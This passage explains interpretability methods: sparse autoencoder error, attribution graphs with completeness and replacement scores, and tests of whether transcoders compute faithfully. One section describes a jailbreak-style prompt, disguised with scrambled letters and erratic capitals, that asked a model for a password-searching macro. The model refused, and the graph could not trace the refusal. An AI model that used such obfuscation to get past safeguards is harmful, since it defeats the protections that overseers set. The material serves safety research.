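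An SAE can also reduce its error without finding anything new. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, considered concepts that occupy a curve or surface in the space of activations instead of a single direction. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, each extra feature reduced the error by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, and the improvement stopped only after dozens of features. In one simulation where just one of the concepts was of this kind, an SAE with 100 million features had found only 3 million distinct concepts.

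Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. If they do, some of what Engels and colleagues attribute to absent features may be finer coverage of features that smaller SAEs had already found. The SAEs stopped dividing up the toy shapes when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic.

### What a low error allows a researcher to say

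If the FVU is low both overall and outside the dominant direction, a researcher can say that the features describe most of the variation in the activations on the text used to measure it. This is useful because, if the error were high, the real mechanism could easily be in the part the SAE missed.

A high score for explained variance doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In one version of the test, two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the features they learned. Shi and colleagues report much better recovery for some other types of SAE in the same test, so the result doesn't show that SAEs always fail.

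A low error also doesn't show that the network uses the features, because activations can vary a lot along a direction that has little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split a model's internal vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part lay along directions to which the model's output was especially sensitive, and it typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance. The researchers asked the model to name something from a category and swapped in the corresponding part of a different concept's vector. The swapped-in concept appeared in the model's top five answers 59% of the time. When they swapped the other part, which accounted for over 90% of the variance, it appeared 5% of the time. The experiment used proprietary models and Shi and colleagues know of no replication, so the exact percentages may not carry over to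 other models.

For the same reason, a small unexplained part can still be important. Researchers include it in their diagrams as "error nodes" to study how much it contributed to a particular output. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that a replacement model computes its output in the same way as the original.

### What to report

An average over many layers and a large collection of general text can hide a bad reconstruction exactly where the claim needs a good one. Suppose a researcher claims that a particular SAE feature contributes to a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. The report should include:

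- The FVU, $L_0$ and rise in loss for every layer the claim involves, with the FVU also given outside the dominant direction. In Pythia-1.4B, that direction held 93–94% of the variance at two earlier layers but 11% at the last, so the total FVU has a very different meaning at different depths.
- The error on the harmful requests themselves, at the tokens where the feature is supposed to act. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so a score from long documents may not apply to short prompts or the other way round. They also found that larger SAEs mostly have high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the reconstruction is poor on an important prompt, switching to a bigger SAE may not help much.
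- The error of a simpler method with the same number of coefficients. One option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Outside the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that 64 fixed PCA directions left 59% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 separately for each token left 47%, and the SAE left 32%. An error of 32% looks bad alone, but the comparison shows that the SAE captured structure that PCA did not.

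## Trace how much of the output depends on the unexplained part

A researcher can't tell from a reconstruction score whether the missing part mattered to a particular answer. An attribution graph helps by tracing one output on one prompt back to the features and reconstruction errors that contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method below for their replacement models.

### How to build an attribution graph

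The graph starts from the replacement model. Because a feature of the cross-layer transcoder can write to its own layer and all later ones, the approximate MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features up to that point:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k\to\ell}\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ lists the activations of the features at layer $k$, and $W_{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions that those features write at layer $\ell$.

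The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features. With errors of around 11.5%, the uncorrected 18-layer replacement chose a different top token from the original model about half the time. This test was harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on easy tokens could be better.

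To study a particular prompt, they correct the replacement at every layer and token. They run the original model, record the true MLP output $y_\ell$, and add back whatever the transcoder missed:

$$y_\ell = \hat y_\ell + e_\ell, \qquad e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat y_\ell$$

They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces every activation and output logit exactly.

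This match is exact by construction, because $e_\ell$ is defined as the part that is missing. A transcoder with random features would match just as well. So would one whose features never activated, although its error terms would be the entire MLP output and it would explain nothing. The match is therefore no evidence that the features describe the real mechanism. It is useful for bookkeeping, because all of the MLPs' output on that prompt is now assigned to either a feature or an error term.

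Freezing makes the bookkeeping simple. Once the attention weights are fixed, doubling a feature's activation doubles what a head carries forward from it. The effect of a source $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a single number:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection to $t$ of weight 1.5 contributes 3 to $t$'s input. If another feature contributes −1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input is 2.5, and $t$ becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which builds similar graphs for the Qwen-3 models, notes that these values are exact only when the frozen quantities are held fixed.

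The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends there. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

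### The replacement and completeness scores

Measuring influence requires following indirect routes as well as direct ones. The calculation takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total going into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. These shares form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of $A$ cover paths of one step, those of $A^2$ cover paths of two steps, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

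$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Two scores come from this matrix. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that runs all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features, without starting at an error node. The completeness score judges each node separately. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define it as the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In symbols,

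$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

where $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output (1 for the output itself) and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of that node's inputs that come from errors. The sum covers only nodes that have inputs.

Consider a graph with one token, one feature and one output. The output takes 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature takes 0.7 from the token and 0.3 from another error node. The row of $B$ for the output is:

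| Source | Influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Feature | 0.8 |
| Error feeding the output directly | 0.2 |
| Token, through the feature | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Error feeding the feature | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |

The replacement score is 0.56, and the other 0.44 traces back to errors. The completeness score is a weighted average of the non-error shares. The output has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 0.8, so the score is (0.8 + 0.56)/1.8, or about 0.76.

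Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit for each step, whereas losses multiply along a path in the replacement score. If every node took 20% of its input from errors, completeness would be 0.80 for paths of any length, but the replacement score would be 0.80 for one step, 0.64 for two and 0.51 for three.

Path length may explain why two graphs with similar completeness scores had very different replacement scores. Ameisen and colleagues built both graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph built with per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The steps were almost equally well explained, but the per-layer graph probably had more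 of them. On a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.40 for the per-layer graph, close to the actual replacement scores. The calculation is rough because it mixes two prompts, but it suggests that shorter paths account for most of the gap in replacement scores.

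Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original model also takes fewer steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. If the model does pass the information along that chain, the cross-layer graph scores better but describes the mechanism less accurately.

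### What the scores can and can't tell a researcher

The replacement score is calculated from absolute values, which is one reason a score of 0.61 does not mean that the graph explains 61% of the behaviour. If a feature contributes +6 to a node and an error contributes −5, they count as 55% and 45% of the node's input, although together they add only 1.

More seriously, a small share of the influence can determine the answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Features representing the planned word accounted for only a modest share of the influence on the output, even when the model was right. They suggest that much of the rest flowed through features that promote an article without favouring "a" or "an". Yet setting the planned-word features to zero made the models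 worse at producing "an".

An error node could have the same role. Suppose "a" and "an" each receive 9 units from features that call for an article, and "an" receives 1 more from an error node. The error supplies only 10% of the input to "an", but without it the two words would tie. To explain why the model chose one word over another, it is more useful to trace the difference between their logits than to quote an overall score.

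The scores can also disagree with reconstruction error. Der and colleagues compared graphs built from several kinds of SAE on 300 conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was a "nested" SAE, trained to reconstruct both individual tokens and the average activation over a whole turn of the conversation. Its error on individual tokens was slightly worse than a standard SAE's (0.167 against 0.162), but it had the highest completeness and replacement scores. A difference in error that small is weak evidence about which SAE is better, but the result does mean that the graph scores carry information that reconstruction error does not. Both scores also rose as conversations got longer, for reasons the researchers have not established, so two methods should be compared on the same prompts.

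### Pruned graphs explain less

When researchers prune a graph, they can recalculate the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
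| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers completeness by 17 points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the claim. The 55-node graph may be enough to show that a particular route exists, but it is weaker support for the claim that no other route contributed.

The diagrams in papers are usually even simpler. Researchers group related features into "supernodes" and draw only the groups that seem interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, which often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Quoting the full graph's score beside such a diagram would therefore be misleading.

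Researchers can score a simplified graph directly. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interactive graphs, does this by counting only grouped features as explained, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). This completeness score is stricter than the full graph's score of the same name, so researchers need to report which one they used.

### When the trail ends in error nodes

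Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the point where the answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The text was very unlike what the transcoder had learned to reconstruct, which may explain the errors. This is a problem for safety work because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text.

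At least the graph shows that the explanation is incomplete. The right conclusion is that refusal features were active for reasons the graph doesn't identify.

Ablation tests suggest that error nodes hold more than noise, which makes the output's dependence on them more of a concern. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a related kind of graph from SAEs on each layer's residual stream, MLP output and attention output. Removing the residual-stream errors damaged performance far more than removing the other errors. In preliminary follow-up tests, Gemma-2 2B had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the residual-stream errors destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers brought it back completely. The errors therefore seem to have mattered on this task mainly because those features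 depended on them. The errors may contain intermediate results that an SAE trained on a single layer fails to pick out, but this hypothesis is untested.

### Mechanisms that leave no error

Some omissions don't appear as error nodes at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the following text with "Sally":

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", meaning that the model produced "Sally" because that word appeared earlier. Induction heads probably caused the model to attend to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad". But the graph can't explain why they attended there, because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

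The error scores don't measure this problem. Error nodes contain only the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and the frozen attention patterns are exactly right, so they add no error. A graph could score 1.0 on both completeness and replacement and still omit the whole mechanism. Perturbation tests that keep attention frozen, like those Ameisen and colleagues ran, would not reveal the omission either.

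The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model answers "B", the letter beside 1945, and the graph traces this answer to the "B" in the question but omits the step where the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt. This keeps it to a manageable size, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but those features don't appear in the graph because their activation is zero. If the transcoder correctly predicts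 the MLP outputs with those features off, their omission doesn't add to the measured error.

A researcher who suspects a particular feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but finding it among tens of millions of inactive features is harder. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and concentrating on features active in at least one prompt of the pair. This works when the researcher can think of a good comparison, but it loses some of the appeal of a method meant to find mechanisms without a prior hypothesis.

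A high completeness score also doesn't rule out backup routes that would take over if the main one failed. Earlier work on circuits defined *completeness* differently, in a way that does cover backup routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) considers a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them can reproduce the model's behaviour but has missed half the mechanism. The paper therefore calls a circuit complete only if it and the full model still behave alike after any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. Its circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence passed when the researchers removed parts in two simpler ways. But when they searched for the removals that made the circuit and the model differ most, the difference reached 87% of the model's original preference for the right name.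 An attribution graph's completeness score involves no removals, so it can't detect this kind of failure.

### Explaining where attention goes

Later work has filled in part of the missing attention mechanism. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention head scores each pair of positions before it decides how much weight to give them. The score depends on the vector $x_q$ at the position doing the looking (the query) and the vector $x_k$ at the position it might look at (the key). If SAEs rewrite each vector as a sum of features plus an error, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

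$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i^\top W g_j + \text{terms involving errors}$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the features' contributions to the two vectors, $W$ is a matrix belonging to the head, and the formula omits constant terms. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs to examine, so the researchers rank them by size. They also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, which identifies the heads worth examining.

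For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this recovered two steps. Some heads moved information about "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input that a selected 3–10% of heads used to compute their attention. With a strong enough reduction, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

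The choice of method can also change the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether a banana was the colour named in a question, one set of attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted and another set did so if it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the information these heads used to direct their attention was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question. The features feeding in from "banana" varied a little between the yellow and red versions of the question, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The earlier graphs add up the contributions of all heads, so they would have hidden which set attended to "banana".

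In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which queries and keys interact into a small number of interpretable parts. They find that attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these parts.

The attention a position receives depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain where attention goes. If "Sally" scores 5 and the only alternative scores 3, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the alternative also scores 5, "Sally" gets 50%. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered because they kept another position's score low.

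To track individual heads, the researchers use SAEs on the residual stream at each layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder, because the alternatives they tried accumulated more error. As a result, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study. Error nodes also remain a problem. On the multiple-choice question, they found features for "correct answer" on 1945 and showed that changing them could change the model's choice. But when they tried to trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

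## Test whether the simplified model computes in the same way as the original

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so it explains the original network only to the extent that the two compute their outputs in the same way. Researchers call this property mechanistic faithfulness. A low reconstruction error doesn't establish it, because the error compares outputs only on the inputs tested. Suppose a network returns the absolute value of a number, and its replacement returns the number unchanged. If all the training data were positive, the replacement would have zero error, yet it would be wrong about every negative number. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data could also produce very inaccurate outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

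Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this concern became more serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only needs to reconstruct an activation accurately from readable features, even if the network doesn't compute with them, but a transcoder that is just as readable and accurate can still misrepresent the computation.

A per-layer transcoder is less able to compute differently from the original network, because it has to match the network's true values at every layer and has only one nonlinear step in which to do it. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same partly sorted list after every step would probably be the same program. But Olah shows that a transcoder can still compute differently from the original within a single layer.

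### A transcoder that memorised something the network had not

The network in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4.

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network, with a penalty for activating many features. The training data were random lists in which each number was either zero or a value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the two features per number that the network uses.

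Olah then replaced some of the training data with copies of a single list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. To see what this feature does, set $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. When the input is $p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it outputs $p$, which is the right answer. On most other inputs, the first three numbers add up to less than 2 and the feature stays off.

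The transcoder learned the memorising feature because of the sparsity penalty. The ordinary solution needs three active features when the input is $p$, but the memorising feature can handle $p$ alone. The ordinary features for those three numbers had shifted so that they no longer activated on $p$. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength.

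The original network treats $p$ like any other list. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised $p$, and could not detect the mistake from the error on $p$.

A small change to the input does expose the difference. If we lower the third number in $p$ to 0.9, the network returns 1, 1 and 0.9 for the first three numbers. The memorising feature's activation falls to 0.9, so if the ordinary features stay off, the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three.

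### Matching the slopes, and its limits

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes that gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers, at the input $p$, the two Jacobians are:

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the network, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends on all three.

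Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training penalty:

$$\lVert J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating every entry for a large layer would take a huge amount of computation. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

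The Jacobian is a sensible target because it reflects a layer's weights without depending on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum over the active neurons, and each term combines one neuron's input and output weights. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, but the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

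The transcoder can partly get around the test by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they still change the slopes. Olah found that the choice of sparsity penalty reduced this problem.

A perfect match may also be the wrong goal if the network uses superposition. Suppose the network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts. When that concept is active, the Jacobian should contain one strong response to it and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that gives the concept a single feature should reproduce the strong response and omit the weak ones.

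Matching slopes on the training data, like matching outputs on it, can fail to tell different functions apart. The absolute value has the same slope at every positive number as the function that returns its input unchanged, so Jacobian matching on positive data would not distinguish them. Olah also presents the note as preliminary, with low confidence in its claims, and the note tests the remedy only on the toy model.

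### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder can depart more freely from the original, because an early feature can write directly to the output of a later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model that computes a Boolean function, one with true-or-false inputs and outputs. The researchers knew the correct circuit, which had several steps. The cross-layer transcoder could replace it with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs.

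For example, suppose a two-layer network has binary inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second layer uses those results to return "true" if both pairs differ. Because there are only 16 possible inputs, a cross-layer transcoder can use a lookup table, with one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one pair differs. Each feature writes the first layer's results and, if both pairs differ, the final answer too. The error is zero, and no second-layer feature ever activates.

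The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. When both pairs differ, a faithful transcoder needs three active features, one for each pair and one for the answer, while the lookup table needs only one. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use also depends on how strongly a feature writes, measured as the length of all its output vectors joined together, but the lookup table still has the advantage. Three separate features that each write a vector of length 1 have a total length of 3, whereas one feature that writes all three has a length of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7.

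We could detect the shortcut by erasing the first layer's results before they reach the second layer. The original network could then no longer compute the answer, but the lookup table would still return it.

Language models are much harder to imitate with a lookup table. Forty true-or-false inputs already have more than a trillion combinations, so a transcoder could not use a table for every input, though it might for common phrases.

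The paper describes its evidence from language models as preliminary. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, which suggests that at least one of them is unfaithful. But nobody knows the true circuit in these cases. The cross-layer transcoder may skip steps the model takes, or the per-layer transcoders may add steps it doesn't take.

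The same uncertainty applies to the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt. In the per-layer graph that Ameisen and colleagues built, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through later layers. Their cross-layer graph shows none of this back-and-forth.

### Perturbing the original and the replacement

Researchers can check for differences in how the two models compute by disturbing the original network and testing whether the replacement model predicts the effects. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' influence scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the effects perfectly by size. Influence scores were also better than a feature's activation or its direct edges to the output at predicting how much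 ablating the feature would change the model's output.

A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the original model. But both quantities are absolute values, so the test doesn't check whether a feature excites or inhibits another. Some agreement is also nearly guaranteed, because when researchers freeze the attention patterns, the weights that determine a direct edge from feature A to feature B also determine how ablating A affects B. A more informative test is whether weakening B then weakens a third feature, C, as predicted.

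A broader test compares the models' internal states. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in their 18-layer model and its corrected replacement, with attention frozen in both, and measured how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with the replacement getting the size of the shift about right but the direction somewhat wrong, since two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

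The discrepancies compound over further layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can end up far off. The researchers suspect the size errors arise because the replacement holds the normalization denominators fixed, while the original network recalculates them after a change.

Larger dictionaries reduced reconstruction error, but they predicted direction slightly less well, if anything, and made larger errors in size. A researcher who chose between dictionaries on reconstruction error alone could therefore pick the less faithful one. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as cross-layer ones. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster.

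These tests support claims such as "suppressing this group of features weakens that group a layer or two later", but not precise predictions about effects many layers away. They also give little reason to trust every link in a long chain.

Ameisen and colleagues' case studies usually passed their perturbation tests, but the tests were fairly lenient. The researchers typically changed several features at once and checked only whether the effect went in the expected direction. They also tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation instead of turning them off. Anyone who reports such a test should state how strong the intervention was and how many layers they tried.

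### Comparing features with the network's own neurons

A more direct test would compare a transcoder's features with the true units of computation, but nobody has a list of those for an ordinary language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model whose units are known. They trained it on children's stories and gave each MLP 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active at once. This forces the neurons to specialise, and the MLP's output is always the sum of 8 known vectors.

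They then trained a transcoder on one layer, with the same number of features and the same limit of 8. Its normalised error was only 0.01, but when they paired each neuron's output vector with the most similar one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE trained on the layer's output did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Poor matches for rarely active neurons may explain some of the gap between the transcoder's low error and its imperfect similarity, because the average similarity counts every neuron equally while the error depends mostly on neurons that are often active. The gap is still large, given that the transcoder has exactly the right number of features and reproduces 99% of the output as measured by normalised error.

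Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked whether features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models match individual neurons in those models. They treated each neuron as two units because its large positive and large negative activations usually occur on different inputs. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

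Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but activate far more often than other features. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder two-thirds of the way through the model, they made up 9% of the features and 64% of the activations. They were generally much less common in early layers.

They also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this agreement by treating each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity. By this measure, the memorising transcoder in the absolute-value example would score 0.58 at $p$. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

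| Part of the transcoder | Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

An approximation with so few active features can't be expected to score 1. But in late layers, keeping only the most active neurons gave scores 0.1–0.2 higher than the transcoders did with the same number of active units.

Part of this result follows almost automatically, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. A feature that copies an active neuron must agree with the Jacobian to some extent. The other features add little to the agreement, which is more informative because a feature that correctly combined several neurons should agree with the Jacobian too.

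The slopes describe only small changes, but an ablation experiment on arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Shabalin and Piotrowski followed up work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features corresponding to these neurons in published transcoders. Ablating those features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same part of the activation space, but none had a strong effect.

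Even a transcoder feature that matches a neuron may not correspond to a single concept. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's specialised neurons. A transcoder that copied those dense neurons perfectly would be faithful to the MLP's weights, but its features would be very hard to interpret.

### Which features recur in a new training run

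If a feature reflects something in the network, we would expect it to reappear when we train a second transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They began with TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. With 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 9% of the others. With a million features, the figures were about 91% and 1%. Using roughly 30 times as many features only raised the number that recurred from 9,800 to 22,000.

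This seems to be because many of the other features hardly learn anything. After training, the input directions of neuron features were almost unrelated to their random starting values. The input directions of the other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values, so much of what distinguishes these features is left over from the random start.

JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own activation threshold, gave a different result. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred in a second run, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. Their claim that only neuron features recur is too strong, particularly because most of the published transcoders they examined use JumpReLU.

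A transcoder's starting values can also change what it learns without changing how well it performs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski began training with input directions close to those of neurons, the share of features with at least a moderate match to a neuron's input direction rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss, and did so faster. A researcher therefore could not have used the reconstruction score to decide which of the two dictionaries better described the network.

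The study offers limited evidence about cross-layer transcoders. In two published examples, features that wrote more to later layers matched individual neurons less closely, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. This fits the worry that cross-layer features skip steps, but a faithful feature that combined neurons from several layers would also match any single neuron less closely.

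### Neurons as a replacement model, and what transcoders do better

If neuron features do most of the useful work, perhaps researchers could build the replacement model from neurons and avoid transcoders altogether. Ameisen and colleagues tried setting weakly active neurons to zero, and found that transcoders were clearly better at both reconstruction and interpretability. Shabalin and Piotrowski also got poor results from pruned neurons at first. They then trained a linear correction to the pruned output $y$:

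$$\hat y = W y + b$$

With this correction, the neuron-based models matched the original's predictions better than the transcoders did, despite having a much higher FVU. The researchers measured the match with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next token. Adding more correction terms lowered the FVU but did not improve the predictions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

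The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and describe no such training for the transcoders. A simplified model can also match the final predictions while computing them differently, but that risk is smaller than usual here, because the units are the network's own neurons and a linear correction can't add a new nonlinear step.

Beyond reconstruction, transcoders are much better than neurons at representing rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security" and, for each, selected the single transcoder feature and the single neuron that best detected it in Gemma 3 4B. The text that most activated each one contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and essentially none of the neurons. This advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained, since the figure for one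 TopK transcoder on Qwen 3 4B was only 2.6%. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment and programming languages, single neurons did as well as single transcoder features or better.

Transcoder features are also easier to interpret than neurons when they activate weakly, because a neuron's weaker activations are more likely to mix unrelated meanings. The strongest activations of both are about equally easy to interpret. Attribution graphs built with the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, at the numbers of active features researchers normally use.

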